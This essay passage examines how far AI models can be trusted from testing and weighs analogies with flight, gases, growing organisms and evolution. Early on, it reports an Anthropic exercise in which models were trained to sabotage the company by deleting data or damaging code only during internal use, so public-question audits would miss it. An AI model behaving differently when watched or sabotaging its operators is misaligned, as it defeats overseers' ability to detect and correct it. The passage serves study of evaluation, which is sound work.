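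Suppose a hospital then wants to use the finished model to answer patients' questions. Neither its loss nor the record of other models trained the same way is enough to approve it. If the hospital tested the model on 3,000 questions and found no harmful answers, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 would be harmful. With 10,000 questions a day, up to ten answers a day could still be harmful.

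This calculation assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what patients will ask, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The sample has to come from the hospital's own patients, because a model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A cookery website that tested the model Marks and colleagues built might have noticed only that the recipes contained too much chocolate, whereas a hospital would have needed to find out that the model avoided telling people to see a doctor.

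The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use can also be wrong. For another exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them for internal work, but generally not otherwise. An auditor who tested them only on questions from the public could have run thousands of tests without seeing anything wrong.

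## How far do the comparisons with flight, gases and living things carry?

An auditor who tests a model on questions from the public and then trusts it with internal work is reasoning by analogy. The two situations have a lot in common, so the auditor expects the model to behave the same way in both. People also reason by analogy when they compare neural networks to aeroplanes, gases, plants or the products of evolution, often to argue about whether we need to know how a network works.

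The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley believed that every discovery not made by accident came from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* suggests he may have exaggerated, but agrees that analogies have led to many fruitful ideas. Whether an analogy is also evidence is a separate question.

### A test for analogies

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse discussed how physicists compare a gas to a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, and Hesse called these shared properties the positive analogy. Billiard balls are also shiny and coloured, unlike molecules, and she called such known differences the negative analogy. The properties that nobody has compared yet make up the neutral analogy, and new predictions come from these. For example, James Clerk Maxwell worked out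 in 1860 that if a gas behaves like colliding balls, it should be equally viscous at high and low pressure. This surprised him, but experiments confirmed it over a wide range of pressures.

A long list of shared properties is not enough. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* points out that two things can have many properties in common without this giving us any reason to expect them to share a particular further one. Hesse therefore also required that the shared properties cause the result in the first case, and that the second case not lack anything essential to it. Paul Bartha developed these ideas in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In outline, his test has two steps:

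1. State how the known features of the first case bring about the result.
2. Check that the same connection could hold in the second case, and that no known difference would break it.

A comparison supports a conclusion only if whatever explains the result in the first case is also present in the second. Even then, it makes the conclusion plausible but not certain.

The stretched test section of the Comet's cabin had the same shape and metal as the airliners in service, but it was a poor guide to how long they would last. A model airship towed through water has much less in common with a real airship, yet it is a good guide to the drag because the two have the same shape and Reynolds number. This fits Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), which defines an analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the objects are similar.

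Which similarities matter also depends on the question. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a hammer and a mask with similar texture and colours. The resemblance is superficial if we want to know how hard they are to carry around, but it is what we need to know if we want to hang them on a wall.

Some philosophers doubt that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because it takes knowledge of the subject to tell which features matter to the explanation. Bartha's test still requires that knowledge, but it makes people state which features they are relying on.

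### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

Many would-be aviators built machines that flapped their wings like birds, but the machines lacked the right weight, shape or power to get off the ground. Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, called flapping the stumbling block in an article in Smithsonian Magazine (2020). Watching birds glide was more helpful, because a gliding bird gets its lift from curved wings that it holds still, and an inventor could build those.

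In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used a comparison with flight to criticise people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains are also networks of neurons. He wrote that the two shared only a "spiderwebby look", and asked why nobody compared neural networks to an earthworm's brain instead.

Yudkowsky suggested asking how shocked we would have a right to be if a prediction failed. If Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, we could fairly be astonished, because astronomers have a very well-tested theory of its motion. An alchemist who coats lead with lemon glaze because gold is also yellow has no right to be surprised when it stays lead. He thought the hopes for neural networks were like the alchemist's. The Wright brothers, by contrast, had calculated that their aeroplane would fly, and Yudkowsky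 was fairly confident that they did not mention birds in their final calculations.

*Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), another of his posts, makes the same point about computer chips. A chip can add because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because the beads of solder on the circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus.

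In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with a man who loved neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that this ignorance was bad. He added that it's hard to build a flying machine if we know only that birds somehow fly, and that we need the concept of lift to see how something unlike a bird could fly. The post lists five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain and typing in a huge number of common-sense facts.

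When the forum LessWrong reran the post in 2012, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produced such algorithms. By 2023 neural networks were far more capable, and the argument resumed. Critics on LessWrong said that Yudkowsky had confidently dismissed the approach that went on to succeed. One of them pointed out that the Montgolfiers had built working balloons with a mistaken theory. This critic also reversed the remark about lift, arguing that people need to observe many different things that fly before they can form a concept of lift.

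Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had attacked a bad reason for believing in neural networks, not the belief itself. Someone can consistently think that networks will work and that most people who expect this have poor reasons. The defenders also read the posts as a warning about safety. When the man said that neural networks solve problems, Yudkowsky did not deny it, but said only that it was bad not to know how they do it.

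### What the 2008 posts claimed

*Failure by Analogy* mostly fits the defenders' reading. It argues that resembling a brain is no reason to expect a network to think, which would remain true even if networks succeeded for other reasons. There is also good evidence that Yudkowsky was worried about safety. In the conversation, he says that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict a good outcome. *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008) sets a higher standard for believing that an AI will be friendly than for believing that it will work. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* concedes that people might succeed without understanding intelligence, and says that two of the five methods, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually.

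But several passages are about what people can build. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* asks AI designers to explain, without mentioning brains, how their algorithm will produce intelligence, and says that nobody will succeed in designing AI unless they can answer. It adds that expecting a neural network to think is as unreasonable as building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping that it walks, unless the network is as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. *Failure By Affective Analogy* says, "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't", though Yudkowsky allows for various caveats. The remark about lift is also about whether a machine will fly, not whether it will be safe.

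These claims about capability were wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a famous problem about the limits of computation, open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The systems that wrote these proofs were trained neural networks, and their builders had no theory of intelligence that would have let them work out how a network would find a proof.

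One participant in the 2023 exchange suggested that the builders understood more than either side acknowledged. The builders certainly knew a lot about training, such as how to choose a step size, but this knowledge was more like the Wrights' tables of measurements than a theory of why wings produce lift.

The argument about the computer chip fails even for addition. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add by combining waves, although nobody programmed that method into it. The people who trained it only needed to know the right answers so they could calculate the loss. Similarly, people can train a network on problems they can't solve themselves, as long as they can check the solutions, and a proof is usually much easier to check than to find.

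The comparison between early balloons and neural networks supports one conclusion, that builders can succeed with a poor theory. In both cases, they could do so because they could try something, see whether it worked and keep what did.

The comparison is much less reassuring about safety. The Montgolfiers could see their balloon rise, but Pilâtre de Rozier learned that his fire was too close to the hydrogen only when his craft burned. Similarly, a developer can measure whether a model solves a problem today but can't directly observe what it will do in an untested situation. Yudkowsky therefore has a stronger case when he warns that people can't predict a good outcome from an AI they don't understand than when he claims that they couldn't build one.

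Another defence is that working without understanding is inefficient. Gradient descent uses no understanding of intelligence, and it takes enormous amounts of data and computation to produce a capable network. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that working without insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying". Chemists can also do things that alchemists couldn't. But nobody knows how much data and computation a theory of intelligence would save, since there isn't yet one to try.

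Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent at the time, also underestimated training. He wrote in 2008 that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI would need to inherit a vast stock of human knowledge. Language models do inherit such knowledge, but they get most of it by learning to predict ordinary text.

### Gases and neurons

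Physicists can predict and control a gas using a few variables such as temperature and pressure. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, at a level between single neurons and behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording object that the atoms of a gas are all the same, can trade places and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of events as far back as the animal's birth.

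If two identical molecules in a gas swap velocities, the total energy and average pressure stay the same. A molecule's past also has little effect, because in ordinary air it collides several billion times a second, and its velocity soon becomes unrelated to its earlier one.

A similar swap can ruin a neural network. Network A, which detects when exactly one of two switches is on, calculates

max(0, *x* + *y*) − 2 × max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

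If its two units trade their outgoing weights, 1 and −2, the output for a single switch changes from 1 to −2.

Parts don't have to be identical for a simple law to hold. Air is a mixture of molecules with different masses, and it still follows the ideal gas law closely. A trained network's condition depends on its history, which is a more serious problem for the comparison and makes the network more like a used gear than a gas.

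Trained networks mostly lack the features that explain the gas laws, so the comparison with gases by itself gives us little reason to expect networks to follow simple laws. The loss does fall predictably as networks and their training data grow, which is good evidence that some averages are predictable. But that evidence comes from measuring networks, not from any similarity to gases.

The reply also does not refute Lillicrap and Kording, who doubt that there is a short description of *how* a brain performs complicated tasks. Temperature and volume capture almost everything that affects a gas's pressure, whereas a network's loss leaves out most of what people want to know about its answers.

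The units in a layer of a network usually start with random weights from the same distribution, and the same learning rule applies to all of them. Averaged over many random starts, the units are therefore interchangeable, and theorists can treat a very wide layer somewhat like a gas. But in any one trained network, one unit may detect curves while its neighbour detects fur. A theory can thus predict the average of many training runs but not what each unit does in one of them.

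Lillicrap and Kording add that brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks. A brain may consist of largely separate modules, for instance, or be so noisy that its fine details can't matter much. Neuroscientists would have to study brains to establish this, since the success of the gas laws is no evidence for it.

### Grown, not crafted

People often say AI is hard to understand because companies grow it instead of crafting it. *Grown, Not Crafted*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs, although they are code running on computers, violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

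Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, explains where this comparison holds. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds and amount of water but doesn't control how a plant forms its leaves. Likewise, the builders of a language model choose its data, architecture and objective but not the mechanisms it develops. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that people can reliably produce something without being able to explain how it works.

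Some people have denied that this is true of AI. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz persuaded the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and others to sign a statement that recent advances had solved the problem. Carmack later called the statement "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. A reviewer took a milder version of this view, criticising one of Trott's papers on the grounds that people already knew, more or less, how language models work.

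Researchers have much better access to a network than the comparison with growing things suggests. A botanist can't record the state of every cell in an oak, return the tree to the way it was last spring or grow a second oak that differs in a single cell. Someone who has a network's weights can copy it, change one weight and run both versions on the same text as often as they like. Developers can also save a network at many points during training and go back to any of them. Repeating the training is less reliable, because tiny differences in rounding can lead to a different network. A network resembles a plant in this respect, since two cuttings from one rose bush won't grow into identical bushes.

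Trott mainly complains that the phrase doesn't convey what people fail to understand. He offers a more exact picture. Suppose engineers build a machine out of cogs and levers and train it to give off certain patterns of exhaust. To their surprise, it also learns to drive. They can see every cog, but they don't know why training had this effect or which cogs make the machine move forward. Researchers who study language models are in a similar position.

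Researchers have identified some of the mechanisms inside language models. One example is the induction circuit, which they have found in several models. It finds an earlier place in the text where the current word appeared and predicts the word that came next there. If a story has already mentioned "the heron", the circuit makes "heron" more likely the next time the model reaches "the".

The word "grown" may also lead people to conclusions that the comparison doesn't support. Animals struggle to stay alive because they descend from ancestors that did. Nobody produces a language model by breeding the survivors of earlier ones, so researchers can't use the comparison to predict whether a model will resist shutdown and have to test the model instead.

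*If Anyone Builds It* also uses living things to argue that people could one day understand intelligence. Many scientists once wrongly believed in vitalism, the idea that physics and chemistry could never explain life. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares intelligence beyond explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation will be short. Biologists abandoned vitalism long ago, and they still haven't located all the enhancers in the human genome.

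### Evolution as an engineer

Natural selection is a search that nobody directs, and it produced the human brain. Gradient descent is an automated search that produces trained networks. Many people therefore expect engineers to create artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the way evolution created us. They would run a search until it found an intelligent algorithm, without understanding what they had found.

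Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that this is unlikely. He prefers a different comparison:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning during a person's life | Training |
| How the adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

In the right-hand column, engineers take the place of evolution because they write the learning code themselves. Byrnes supports this with the example of flight. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built something and tested it, rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines.

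He also argues that automated search works well for finding an algorithm that is extremely complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It is less suited to finding a learning algorithm, which has fairly simple principles but takes a long time to try out.

Suppose each trial of a new learning algorithm takes a month. A search that tries one version at a time gets 120 results in ten years. If each result shows only whether the new version beat the old one, the search has gained at most 120 bits, about what it takes to store 15 letters. That could be enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm from scratch.

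One reader objected that the history of flight is a weak guide to machine learning, which, unlike aeronautics, already relies on massive automated search. Byrnes partly accepted this. Another reader pointed to an evolutionary search that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a well-known method for learning from rewards. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately included this method among the search's options. He estimated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, which had to fit into thousands of lines of human-written code.

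A more serious objection concerned GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent had therefore found a learning algorithm that nobody had written. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning could support an ever-growing body of knowledge unless the weights also changed.

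This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2021. Language models can solve very hard problems while their weights stay fixed, by writing out long chains of reasoning and reading them back. People write the training code, as Byrnes says, but much of the models' ability comes from algorithms that training found. It is still unclear whether a machine that kept learning for years, as people do, would need a different design.

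Evolution is a poor guide to how long training should take. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined two parents with sixteen children, only two of whom reproduce. Selection then keeps one child in eight, which amounts to three bits of information per generation. At every step, gradient descent computes which way to move each of a network's weights, which may number in the billions.

People who work on AI safety also use evolution to argue that a network may end up with goals its builders did not intend. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. The usual explanation is that selection acted only on how our ancestors behaved in their own surroundings. Different motives could have led to the same behaviour there, and some of those motives lead to quite different behaviour today.

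Training likewise depends on what a network does with its training examples. Networks A and B fitted all four cases equally well but disagreed about a switch that was stuck halfway. Training therefore shares with evolution the feature that the explanation relies on, and the comparison supports the conclusion that training *can* produce unintended goals. It doesn't show how likely this is. That depends on which of the many possible networks gradient descent tends to find, and gradient descent searches very differently from evolution. Byrnes criticizes the evolution analogy but still expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals, whichever way people build it.

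| Comparison | Shared feature | Difference that matters | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early flight | Builders can try a design and see whether it works | A model may behave differently in a test, but a balloon doesn't | People can build capable AI before they have a theory of intelligence |
| Gases | Very many parts, with averages that people can measure | The parts of a trained network have different roles and keep effects of their past | It is worth looking for laws about averages |
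| Growing organisms | The maker sets the conditions but not the mechanisms | Researchers can read, copy and change every weight | People can produce a network without being able to explain it |
| Evolution | A search keeps changes that improve the results | People write the learning code, and each step of training adjusts all the weights | Training can produce abilities and goals that nobody chose |
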